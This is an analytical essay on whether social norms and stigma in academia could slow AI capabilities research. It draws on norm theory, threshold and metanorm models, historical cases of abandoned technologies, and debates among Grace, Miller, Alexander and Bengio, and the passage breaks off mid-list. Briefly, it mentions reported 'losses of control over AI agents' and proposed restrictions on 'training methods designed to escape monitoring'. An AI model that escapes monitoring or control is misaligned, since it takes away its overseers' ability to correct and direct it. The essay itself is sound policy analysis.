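# Social norms in academia as a brake on AI capabilities research: evidence from other fields

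## Research norms, stigma and the proposal to apply them to AI

A social norm is an informal rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. Scientists follow many such rules. They cite the work they build on, do not delay a rival's manuscript while refereeing it, and mostly avoid topics their colleagues consider dangerous or disreputable. Some people now want a similar norm against capabilities research, which is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, and expect it to slow this research.

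The proposal arose around 2022 and 2023 among people worried about an AI catastrophe. Two early discussions are Katja Grace's *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022) and Geoffrey Miller's *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). Most training of the most capable models now happens inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a norm that begins in universities would have to spread beyond academia.

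### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an influential definition in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if enough members of P know that R exists and applies to S, and if they prefer to follow it on condition that they hold certain beliefs about other people:

- an empirical expectation: enough others in P do follow R;
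- a normative expectation: enough others in P think that I ought to follow R. Some people need a further belief before they comply, namely that those others may punish or reward them.

The punishments are informal and run from gossip through open censure to ostracism.

Suppose a doctoral student is offered a project on making language models better at planning. If a norm against capabilities research is working, the student believes that few peers take such projects and that peers would think badly of anyone who did, and perhaps worries about losing a good reference letter. The definition of a social norm doesn't include the student's own opinion about the dangers of AI. That opinion may strongly affect what the student does, but its effect is separate from the norm's.

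A norm can exist while nobody obeys it, because people may prefer to follow it only if they think others do. Bicchieri distinguishes the people who have this conditional preference from the people who actually follow the rule. A field could be full of researchers willing to stop if their rivals stopped, and still not slow down.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how a norm can change people's choices. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Players who care only about these payoffs defect whatever they expect of the other, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. In Bicchieri's account, a norm of cooperation changes how its followers rank the outcomes. They like mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then defecting alone, and they like cooperating alone least. They therefore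 cooperate if they expect the other player to cooperate, and defect if they don't. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. If cooperation means holding back from a line of research, restraint could last for years and still collapse once people came to expect others to break it.

A private moral conviction does not depend on what colleagues accept. One can tell whether a physicist refuses weapons work out of conviction by asking whether they would still refuse if every colleague accepted it.

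A professional code also differs in that an institution writes it down and enforces it on its own members. Baronchelli (2023), in *Shaping New Norms for AI*, gives the example of a university, which can punish students for breaking its code of conduct but cannot stop them from enrolling somewhere with different rules. Similarly, soon after ChatGPT appeared, several large publishers barred authors from listing it as a co-author, a rule that binds only people who want to publish with them.

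A law covers everyone in a jurisdiction, the state enforces it, and a legislature can change it by a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that there is no comparably simple way to change a norm on purpose, which complicates a proposal to create one.

Stigma is a lasting loss of standing that attaches to a kind of work and to the people who do it. It is more severe than disapproval of a single act. Miller describes a contagion in which stigma spreads from a small AI laboratory to the large company that owns it, and then to that company's suppliers. A moratorium is an agreed, usually temporary, halt to a defined kind of research. It does not require stigma, because scientists can pause an experiment that they all consider respectable until they know how to do it safely.

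### How disapproval could slow a field

Grace expects broad condemnation of AI progress to trickle down into job choices, laboratory policies and national laws. Miller traces the effect through talent, funding, suppliers and legislation. Put together, and with academic life added, the routes are roughly these:

- Fewer students enter. A student who keeps hearing that a field is shameful picks another thesis topic. Teachers and fellow students apply the pressure, and the student need not agree with them.
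- Staff leave, or cost more. An engineer who dislikes telling relatives about the job moves to cybersecurity or computer games, or stays for a higher salary. Here the pressure comes from colleagues, friends and family. Miller thinks AI researchers are unusually exposed to it, because they have other well-paid options and little practice at being disliked.
- Funders and journals refuse. Many investors already avoid tobacco and gambling companies, and a grant panel or an editor could treat a line of AI research the same way. A fairly small number of people decide: programme officers, referees, editors, fund managers.
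- Collaborators stay away. A statistician declines to co-author a paper, or a cloud-computing firm declines a customer. Peers and business partners do this, often to protect their own names.
- The public becomes ready for a law. In Miller's example, the horror of mustard gas in the First World War made it fairly easy to agree on international bans on chemical weapons. Voters and campaigners push, and legislators act.

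Journalists can affect every one of these routes without hiring or funding researchers, because they shape what people believe about each other. A report that many scientists refuse a kind of work raises readers' empirical expectations, and a report that the public is appalled by it raises their normative expectations. Miller expects journalists covering AI's harms to try to provoke outrage, because outrage sells. Coverage can also have the opposite effect, as when an article about how many talented people are joining AI companies makes joining seem normal.

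A company that funds research from its own revenue and publishes little depends less on journal editors and grant panels than a university group does, but it still has to recruit and obey the law.

### Telling capabilities research from safety research

A norm needs a rule that people can apply. Those who want a norm against capabilities research usually want it to exempt safety research, which aims mainly to make AI systems controllable and to understand their risks. In principle, the distinction is fairly clear. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research (the part of safety research that tries to make systems behave as intended) has to demonstrate what nobody can make the system do.

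Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of how the contrast between safety and capabilities research breaks down. People judge a model's outputs, and training then pushes the model toward outputs like those they judged good. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step toward harder alignment problems. It also makes chatbots more pleasant and useful, and so easier to sell. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defends the decision to work on it, arguing that safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed up capabilities, so their accidental contribution should be small, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano's "wild" guess was that this work, together with early language-model training, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

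Others thought this far too low. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and compared the product's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano and the critic had moved closer by the end of the exchange. Christiano estimated the delay from not releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, and the critic estimated the product's acceleration at eight to sixteen weeks. Neither figure is a measurement, and two well-informed people arguing in good faith about one of the field's best-documented cases still differed severalfold on the size of the effect and disagreed about how much of it to attribute to RLHF.

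The overlap between safety and capabilities research may not be limited to one technique. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* calls the split between the two a myth, arguing that advances in safety almost always bring powerful AI closer. One reason, given in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), is that a system its owners cannot control is of limited use for automated research or for sale. Alignment problems may therefore be holding capabilities back, and solving them would remove that obstacle. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* makes a similar argument about teaching AI systems the skills that safety research needs, such as handling messy conceptual questions with no answer key. Its example is the instruction to "think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers from a model and led to a new generation of reasoning models.

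A commenter replied to that last argument that one could make a model much better at Ainu, a language with few living speakers, without making it much better at debating ethics in English, and that skill in moral philosophy might be separable from skill in engineering in the same way. This seems right for some narrow skills, but it doesn't justify the general distinction, because much safety work consists of running experiments on large models, and getting better at that also means getting better at building them.

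The practical problem with a norm is that people can evade it. Bicchieri retells an anthropologist's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would later have to repay. This let them avoid situations where the norm of reciprocity applied, without breaking it. People can also argue about which situation they are in. A researcher who would lose standing for capabilities work has a strong incentive to describe it as safety work, and may well do so sincerely. One partial remedy is for technical alignment papers to include a short assessment of whether the technique could help irresponsible or malicious users, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends. Another is to tie the norm to a limit so clear that anyone can tell whether a project has crossed it, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, though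 such a limit would leave a lot of capabilities research untouched.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

When nobody does a certain thing, we can't tell why from that fact alone. Bicchieri makes this point about all norms that forbid something, arguing that an observer has to find out what people believe and expect of each other before crediting the norm. Grace's essay gives examples of other causes. US regulators imposed a formal ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though no one was trying to hold penicillin back. So a field may stall because of disapproval, a rule, or a shortage of money, interest or technical promise, and often because of some mixture of these.

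Arguments and formal models can show that a norm would spread or collapse under certain assumptions, but the size of the effect depends on those assumptions. Experiments give better evidence about causes. If an experimenter gives one group different information about what others do, and that group then behaves differently, the experimenter can be fairly sure that the information made the difference. But participants are usually dividing a few dollars, and people may behave differently when their careers are at stake.

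Case histories involve real stakes, but there are few of them and their causes are hard to separate. Counting papers before and after a scandal or a funding limit gives a numerical measure of the effect, though it is only as good as the estimate of what would have happened without the disapproval or the limit. Researchers usually base that estimate on a similar field that wasn't affected. Paper counts also miss work that moved abroad or into a company that doesn't publish.

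Surveys come closest to measuring a norm, because researchers can ask respondents what they expect of others, but they are less reliable evidence of how people behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1934 report by LaPiere, who found widespread hostility to Chinese people in the United States but tolerant behaviour in practice. Evidence from AI research itself does not depend on an analogy with another field, but it covers only a few years. So much money entered the field in that time that a modest effect of disapproval could easily go unnoticed.

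The case histories are also a skewed sample, because the famous examples are ones in which restraint happened. Grace lists technologies that appear to have advanced more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, among them nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. The list serves Grace's purpose of countering the claim that nobody ever holds back a valuable technology, but it doesn't show how often attempts at restraint succeed, because it leaves out the failures. It would look the same if ten of twelve attempts had succeeded, which would strongly encourage anyone hoping to stigmatize capabilities research, or if ten of two hundred had, which would not.

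Some of the bias may run the other way. Any fields that disapproval ended early would have left few papers and no famous story. Grace admits that an outsider struggles to tell a hopeless field from one that scientists have wrongly dismissed.

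## The arguments for and against stigmatizing AI capabilities research

Grace's list of slowed technologies is part of a longer argument about whether anyone should try to slow AI. Grace's first guess is "probably." Grace complains that people who feared extinction from AI had spent years on hugely ambitious technical plans while dismissing social ones as hopeless. Scott Alexander described the same oddity in an August 2022 essay, also released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). Alexander wrote that AI companies and AI safety researchers were roughly like Exxon and Greenpeace would be if both belonged to a "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Alexander considered the argument that safety researchers should at least show a little disapproval when a friend takes a capabilities job.

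### The case for disapproval

Grace mainly argues that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think, so ordinary reluctance can hold back even a valuable technology. Fracking, genetically modified food and recreational drugs are further examples. Grace also points out that people coordinate all the time without a treaty. Many people find Victorian clothes more attractive than modern ones, but hardly anyone wears them in the street because it would now be strange. A norm can survive even when few people believe in the reasons for it. If people are condemned for failing to condemn something, they will condemn it to be safe, which adds to the pressure on everyone else.

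Miller's evidence comes from behaviour genetics and research on intelligence and sex differences, stigmatized fields whose researchers have for decades put up with hostile stereotypes, damaged careers, poor funding and attacks by journalists. Miller thinks the people who remain are unusually thick-skinned and that AI researchers would leave much sooner. Grace agrees that stigma has slowed intelligence research. Neither estimates how large these fields would have been without stigma, so the examples are better evidence that it is unpleasant for researchers than that it slows research. Higher pay in AI also makes Miller's 2023 prediction of a quick exodus less convincing. Miller has since complained that AI companies offer hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars a year, enough for people to ignore their qualms.

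Other supporters prefer norms to laws because norms adapt faster. Suppose a law caps the number of parameters in a model, which are the numbers adjusted during training. A company could store each parameter more precisely and build a more capable model without exceeding the cap. Colleagues would recognize the workaround at once, while a legislature might need years to close the loophole.

Norms can also support a law. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. They suggest that governments begin with funding and publication. They write that most researchers want to obey the law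 and keep a job, so pushing dangerous research outside accepted norms would probably have a large effect. This is a minor point in the proposal, which relies mainly on inspectors, chip tracking and penalties.

### The record of abandoned technologies

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas collected a wider set of cases. States considered or started roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas suspects that the true number of such cases is higher, because people are less likely to remember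 the weapons that states abandoned than the ones they built.

One objection is that many of these technologies may simply have been bad or expensive. Maas writes that electric cars lost out in early twentieth-century America partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. A reader of the essay found this very hard to believe, pointing out that battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, so early electric cars had a serious technical handicap. Another reader answered that culture and engineering are hard to separate, because if drivers had cared more about pollution, batteries might have attracted more investment. That may be true, but if the causes can't be separated, the case is poor evidence for any one of them.

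Maas concedes much of this. Some projects ended because officials thought them unworkable or too costly, others because of political infighting, and only in "a few cases" did concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure seem to be the main reason. The essay also attributes none of its sixteen numbered groups of cases to scientists' disapproval of one another. Most of the cases were government decisions. Although they are good evidence that not every feasible technology gets built, they do little to show that professional stigma can stop one.

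Maas also lists features that made restraint easier in the past: a distant and uncertain payoff, with no profitable products along the way; control by a single institution; and public aversion. AI has these features only weakly or not at all. For example, companies sell each new model they develop.

### Whether careful people leave first

Many critics fear adverse selection, in which stigma drives out scrupulous people and leaves the work to those who care least. Grace summarizes Alexander as objecting that criticism of AI companies would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, so the reckless ones would develop advanced AI first. Alexander asked readers whether they would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044.

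Grace answers that the builders' good intentions hardly matter if superhuman systems are likely to end up with the wrong values whoever builds them. But someone who rejects that premise, and thinks a careful team has a fair chance of making such a system safe while a careless team has almost none, should still prefer OpenAI in 2040. Grace partly concedes this, and would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try."

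Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped found modern AI, took the other side in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Bengio grants that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. On this view, a careful employee who stays may be helping the company go faster.

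A few careful people have left frontier AI companies. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) explains Joe Benton's move to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. As the critics predict, the company lost a safety researcher and no capabilities researcher, although Benton planned to continue safety work from outside. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic soon afterward, in September 2026, with a similar warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key employees who remained there publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing toward catastrophe, so not everyone who stays is indifferent. Benton and Coxon both spoke of danger rather than of what colleagues thought of them, so their cases are better evidence of personal conviction than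 of a social norm.

According to Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, the colleagues who stayed had accepted that "the whole race is happening" and that the best they could do was to make their own work as safe as possible. People who think this way might stop if they expected others to stop.

### Racing, and work that moves elsewhere

Alexander's objection extends to countries. A campaign would slow the United States most, and people elsewhere would then decide how the technology turned out. Grace replies with a simple game. Two sides each choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. With nothing else at stake, each side does better by building whatever the other does. Now suppose that if either side builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10, and that otherwise the payoffs stay as they were. One side's average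 result is then:

| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Building alone now has an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11, for an average of −1. Each side does best by copying the other, like the norm-followers in the prisoner's dilemma, so restraint can last as long as each side expects it from the other.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. With Grace's other payoffs unchanged, copying the other player is the best policy when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Building is always better below that range and never better above it. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, which would make the game a plain arms race. But if the disaster counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, which is not too high for human extinction, the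 lower limit drops to about 8%. Grace presents the payoffs as invented and concludes only that it is far from obvious that the world is in an arms race, which seems right. The case for a norm therefore rests partly on what researchers and governments believe about the risk, since people who think it is tiny have no reason in this game to hold back.

Bengio rejects the race argument more bluntly, because neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. This is a good reason not to care who wins, but it does not show that a norm in one country would slow AI research worldwide. The estimates by Scher and colleagues are discouraging on that point. They think an American halt might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a halt by both countries without wider enforcement perhaps a couple of years.

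Grace answers that norms cross borders more easily than people expect. Countries with different cultures have become similarly cautious about many of the technologies on the list. Grace had also recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and found that the hundred or so who replied were much like Americans. And if only fear of China kept the United States from slowing down, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to agree. These points make an international norm conceivable, but the convergence Grace describes comes from the same list of successes, so it may not be typical.

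Researchers can also move their work into secrecy, though they then lose recruits and the practical know-how that colleagues usually pass on in conversation. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice any large hidden project, but not necessarily a few researchers trying a new approach on ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on their draft treaty, treats people whose permitted work resembles the forbidden kind as especially likely to break the rules. Their immediate colleagues would probably know before any inspector did. An informal norm could therefore add most to a formal ban in small, cheap, unconventional research, provided that colleagues were willing to object.

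### Whether AI is too broad and useful to stigmatize

Companies train large models because customers want them. Critics of a norm against large-scale training argued that stigmatizing researchers would achieve little unless people also stigmatized everyone who uses the results. They added that progress in AI seldom depends on one person or one idea. When a method stops improving, researchers often find that several neglected ones work after some adjustment. If one company closed its laboratory, another would do the work instead.

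A commenter on Alexander's comparison with environmentalism noted that governments could block genetically modified crops with little immediate economic disruption because the crops were new, whereas the whole economy already ran on fossil fuels. AI resembled those crops more in 2022 than it does in 2026, when many firms have built it into their daily work.

Supporters have two replies, which are hard to combine. One is to restrict only some research. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, but restrict better methods for training general-purpose systems, training methods designed to escape monitoring, and advances in making or designing AI chips. This narrow scope also limits how many people a norm has to reach. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few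 hundred people critical to the most advanced work, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Millions more have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

Grace replies that people can obstruct a technology without being precise about what they oppose. Plenty of people who could not explain genetic engineering disliked it, and their dislike still held it back. Obstructing a technology is easier than making it go well. This is plausible for AI too, but vague dislike would also extend to safety research, which uses the same models and often happens in the same companies. A precise norm would spare that work but be harder for ordinary people to apply. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* leaves open where the boundary of restricted research should lie, even though inspectors and auditors would enforce its proposals. Under a social norm, a referee or a student's parents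 would have to draw that boundary without such help.

Grace also guessed, while admitting to having little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would bring a decent slowdown. Later events count against this guess, since leaders who accept the danger can still wait for everyone else to slow down. Bengio reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches to the UN Security Council in the autumn of 2026 that were very similar to Bengio's own, calling recent losses of control over AI agents concerning and saying that the world needs to slow down. Bengio still describes the pace at their companies as relentless, and mentions shareholders, profits and fear of rivals.

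### Whether delay stores up a later jump

A pause in training the largest models would not stop other inputs from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued through a three-year halt to large training runs, one chip could then do work that had needed 27, and the first company to resume could suddenly leap ahead. People would have less time to notice problems and adapt than if progress had been steady.

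This objection is strongest against a norm that covers only huge training runs, and weaker if researchers also stop improving algorithms. Much of the work on algorithms needs fewer chips than a frontier model does, and universities can contribute to it, so academic disapproval could affect it even though companies do the largest training runs. Hardware would still pile up, which is partly why the draft treaty also restricts chip research.

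A related worry is that a delay could come too early, since safety research may be more productive on systems close to the dangerous ones. If so, advocates should save whatever delay they can get for later. Grace thinks these considerations could go either way and knows of no decisive analysis, but defends the value of even a short delay. An extra year gives safety researchers more time, and politics and public opinion can shift a great deal within a year, as they did in February 2020.

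### Silencing dissent, and academic freedom

People can turn stigma against safety research or honest disagreement as easily as against capabilities research. Grace thinks there was something close to a taboo on discussing a slowdown, even among people who feared AI. One reason was that they expected hostility from AI researchers. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, predicted that a push for regulation would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". The industry has more money and prestige than its critics, so the critics might well lose if each side tried to stigmatize the other.

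Miller accepts much harsher methods than Grace describes. In the 2023 essay, Miller describes a panopticon in which people who think AI development is evil watch their friends, relatives and colleagues and report offenders. Miller later urged critics to condemn industry workers as evil and ostracize them, then welcome back anyone who turned whistleblower. Several people who shared Miller's fears objected. One wanted to condemn only the work, because calling people evil closes off conversations that might gradually change their minds. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said that such attacks removed any wish to engage with the attackers, and thought that radicals often delay the causes they support. That is one person's reaction, but a campaign would need to persuade employees like this one.

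Stigma may have a worse effect on honest opinion. A norm can survive with few believers when people condemn others to protect themselves, but this also hides how many people believe in it. A young researcher who found evidence that the danger was smaller than feared would have good reason to keep quiet. Grace describes this mechanism as a way coordination could work, but doesn't discuss how people would end it if the facts changed.

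Academic freedom is the principle that scholars may choose their questions and publish their answers without risking their jobs. Grace quotes Nick Bostrom's prediction that a proposal to defund a feared field would meet "a howl of opposition" from researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but defend it in this case as an unfortunate necessity. Their proposed treaty would bar academics from teaching, supervising or publishing prohibited research. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Courts have not settled whether that rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. A 1979 case over the planned publication of the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb might have done so, but the government dropped it.

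Stigma sends nobody to prison, but unlike a law, it doesn't define the offence or let the accused appeal. A professor who declines to collaborate on a project, or says publicly that it is dangerous, is exercising academic freedom rather than attacking it. Stigma comes into serious conflict with that freedom when hiring committees, editors and grant panels reject competent work because of its topic. Company researchers do not depend on those bodies in the same way, so such a policy would most affect the people who publish their methods openly.

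### Factual questions that divide the two sides

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom to give up for how much safety. Much of it is about facts that other fields can help to settle:

- Where scientists held back, did disapproval stop them, or did a formal rule, a lack of money or a technical failure? Grace and Maas need disapproval to have mattered in at least some cases.
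- Who leaves when work becomes disreputable? Alexander expects the careful to go first. Miller expects most people to go, though high pay may keep them.
- Does the work reappear in another country, in a company or in secret, and after how long? A delay of six months and a delay of twenty years would justify very different efforts.
- Do researchers expect others to hold back, and would they do so themselves if they did? If most of them think the risk is tiny, there may be little conditional willingness for a norm to build on.
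- How clear does the forbidden line have to be? Grace thinks that vague dislike is enough, while the treaty's drafters would have officials define the boundary and keep revising it.
- How far does stigma spread to neighbouring work, including safety research, and does it fade when the evidence changes?
- After a pause ends, does a field return to its earlier pace, stay behind, or jump ahead?

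## Models of how a norm spreads and how defectors undo it

Researchers may be willing to stop if others do, but whether they stop depends on how many others each needs to see stop first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how such groups behave in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

### Thresholds

In Granovetter's threshold model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example is a riot, but the model also covers strikes, migration and walking out of a boring lecture. In capabilities research, a researcher's threshold would be the number of colleagues who must openly refuse such work before that researcher refuses too. Suppose there are 100 researchers, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The researcher with threshold 0 refuses unprompted. That leads the one with threshold 1 to refuse, their two refusals lead the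 next to do so, and eventually all 100 refuse.

If the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first still refuses, but nobody else will join after only one refusal, so the process stops there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

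Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have acted by step t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops at the first point where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When their standard deviation is small, almost nobody acts. As it increases, the number who end up acting rises gradually to about six in 100. Once it passes about 12.2, nearly everyone acts. Granovetter could find no obvious sociological reason for the jump.

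Surveying researchers' average willingness to stop is a poor way to predict whether they will. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives an extreme case. If everyone in a group needs to see just one other person act, no one ever acts, but a much less eager group with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99 will all act. It would be more useful to ask researchers how many colleagues would have to stop before they did, and to find out whether anyone would stop first.

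Chance can also stop a norm from spreading. If thresholds are evenly spread across a profession and departments of 100 people form at random, about 37% of departments will contain nobody with a threshold of 0. In another 14%, one person will refuse but nobody will have a threshold of 1. The norm therefore doesn't spread in just over half of departments, even though all of them draw on the same profession. When Granovetter's colleague simulated groups in which people gave more weight to their friends' behaviour, the group with evenly spread thresholds usually ended with one participant instead of 100.

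This sensitivity comes partly from the unrealistic assumption that people know their thresholds exactly and never act early or late. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed threshold with a probability of acting. In one version, someone with a threshold of 2% of the group has a 45% chance of acting after seeing only 1% act, instead of no chance. People can also change their minds afterwards. Small gaps between thresholds then matter much less, and a few impulsive people can start a cascade even if nobody has a threshold of zero. One stubborn colleague would probably not determine whether a norm spreads or survives. But Macy and Evtushenko keep Granovetter's main point that a group can get stuck far from what most of its members want.

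I would add two doubts about carrying the model over to AI research.

Riots get safer as they grow, so each new participant makes the next one more willing. But when researchers refuse a kind of work, companies may raise pay for those who remain, which gives some people a stronger reason to stay. Refusals are also harder to see than rioting, and a student who quietly picks another thesis topic gives nobody a reason to follow.

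### Opinions people keep to themselves

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes what people privately prefer from what they say in public. In Kuran's model, people weigh the reputation they gain from taking a side against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. The gain in reputation grows with the number of people on that side.

As an example with invented numbers, let S be the share of colleagues whom a researcher expects to speak against capabilities research. Speaking against it earns a reputational reward of S, and going along with it earns 1 − S. A researcher who privately opposes the research also gains 0.5 from being honest, so they will speak out only if S + 0.5 is more than 1 − S, which means S must be above 25%. Suppose that 90 out of 100 researchers privately oppose the research. If they expect only 10% of their colleagues to speak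 out, all 90 stay silent and the field appears to accept the research. If a survey or an open letter convinces them that 30% will speak out, all 90 speak out.

Kuran developed the theory to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. In a study from September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, the CIA called the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the same theory to the East European revolutions of 1989.

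The theory is much better at explaining a sudden change afterwards than at predicting one, because silent opposition and real contentment look alike from outside. Someone who hopes for a norm against capabilities research can always imagine that a hidden majority supports it. Once established, the norm could also collapse just as quickly after a small show of dissent, if researchers had followed it mainly to protect their reputations. Kuran thinks fear of such a collapse is a major reason why revolutionary governments repress even people who risked their lives for the revolution.

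### Why people leave the punishing to others

Both models rest on the assumption that disapproval harms its target. But it also harms the person who expresses it. A professor who won't recommend a student for a job at a frontier AI company may lose a friend and a useful contact, while everyone who favours the norm shares the benefit.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem in 1986 with two computer models, which Galan and Izquierdo later rebuilt in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). In one, the norms game, 20 players each get a chance to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. If all 20 defect, each ends up with 3 − 19 = −16 points, compared with 0 if nobody does. Each of the other players has some chance of seeing a defection, and may then give up 2 points to make the defector lose 9. Players differ in boldness (how much risk of discovery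 they accept) and vengefulness (how often they punish). After every four rounds, the most successful strategies multiply and the least successful disappear, with occasional random changes.

Suppose that each of the other 19 players has a 50% chance of seeing a given defection. If they all punish what they see, the defector gains 3 and loses 85.5 on average, so the norm holds at first. But players who leave the punishing to others do better, because they get the same protection without the losses that come from punishing. Vengefulness therefore declines, until bold players gain by defecting. Galan and Izquierdo ran the game 1,000 times and the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded from only five short runs.

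Axelrod's second game adds a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who see a defection and let it pass. Each other player who notices someone letting a defection pass can make that person lose 9, but loses 2 in doing so. In the same example, a player who punishes the defector loses 2. If the other 18 players are all vengeful and each has a 50% chance of noticing, a player who fails to punish loses 18 × 0.5 × 9 = 81 on average, so punishing is clearly better. But if each player's chance of noticing is only 1%, the expected loss is 1.62, and the player does better by looking away. The break-even chance is about 1.2%.

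The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs. Galan and Izquierdo also found that it almost always held after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed when they ran the model for up to a million. A successful norm leaves few defections to punish, and those few are hard to see. Lenient players then lose almost nothing, so leniency can spread unnoticed until boldness returns. Raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run, because more frequent defections kept the players punishing. By that logic, high pay at AI companies might help sustain a norm, if colleagues punished leniency as harshly as Axelrod assumed.

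People probably wouldn't punish leniency as heavily as Axelrod's game assumes. A player who lets defections go unpunished can lose as much as 3,078 in one round, while defecting gains only 3. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for leniency and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth, the norm quickly collapsed. They consider the lower values more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at the others for failing to complain. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results, so the matter isn't settled. It's also unclear how many years a generation in the model represents, so a norm that eventually fails there might still last long enough to be useful.

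Norms hold up better when people can see defections, which is a problem for any norm that has to reach companies. Colleagues can read a published paper and see who wrote it, but outsiders seldom know who made which improvement inside a company that publishes little.

### When one laboratory is enough

Even a norm that almost everyone follows can fail if one defector can do the forbidden thing alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All members want what is best for everyone, but each judges the step's value with some error. If the step is harmful, it will still be taken if the most optimistic member thinks it is a good idea.

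Let p be the chance that any one member wrongly goes ahead, and N the number of members. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of proceeding with a dangerous project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A norm that halved each laboratory's chance to 2.5% would bring this down to about 40%. Getting it below 10% would require reducing each laboratory's chance to about 0.5%.

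The formula assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If they all relied on the same evidence and always reached the same decision, the chance that at least one would proceed would be 5%, not 64%. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, since they read the same papers and hire from one another. But a decision can come up repeatedly. If each of the 20 had an independent 5% chance of proceeding every year, the chance that at least one would proceed within three years would be about 95%. Profit and rivalry, which the model leaves out, could raise each laboratory's chance.

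Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do it:

- The members share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may fail if they still disagree, or if sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.
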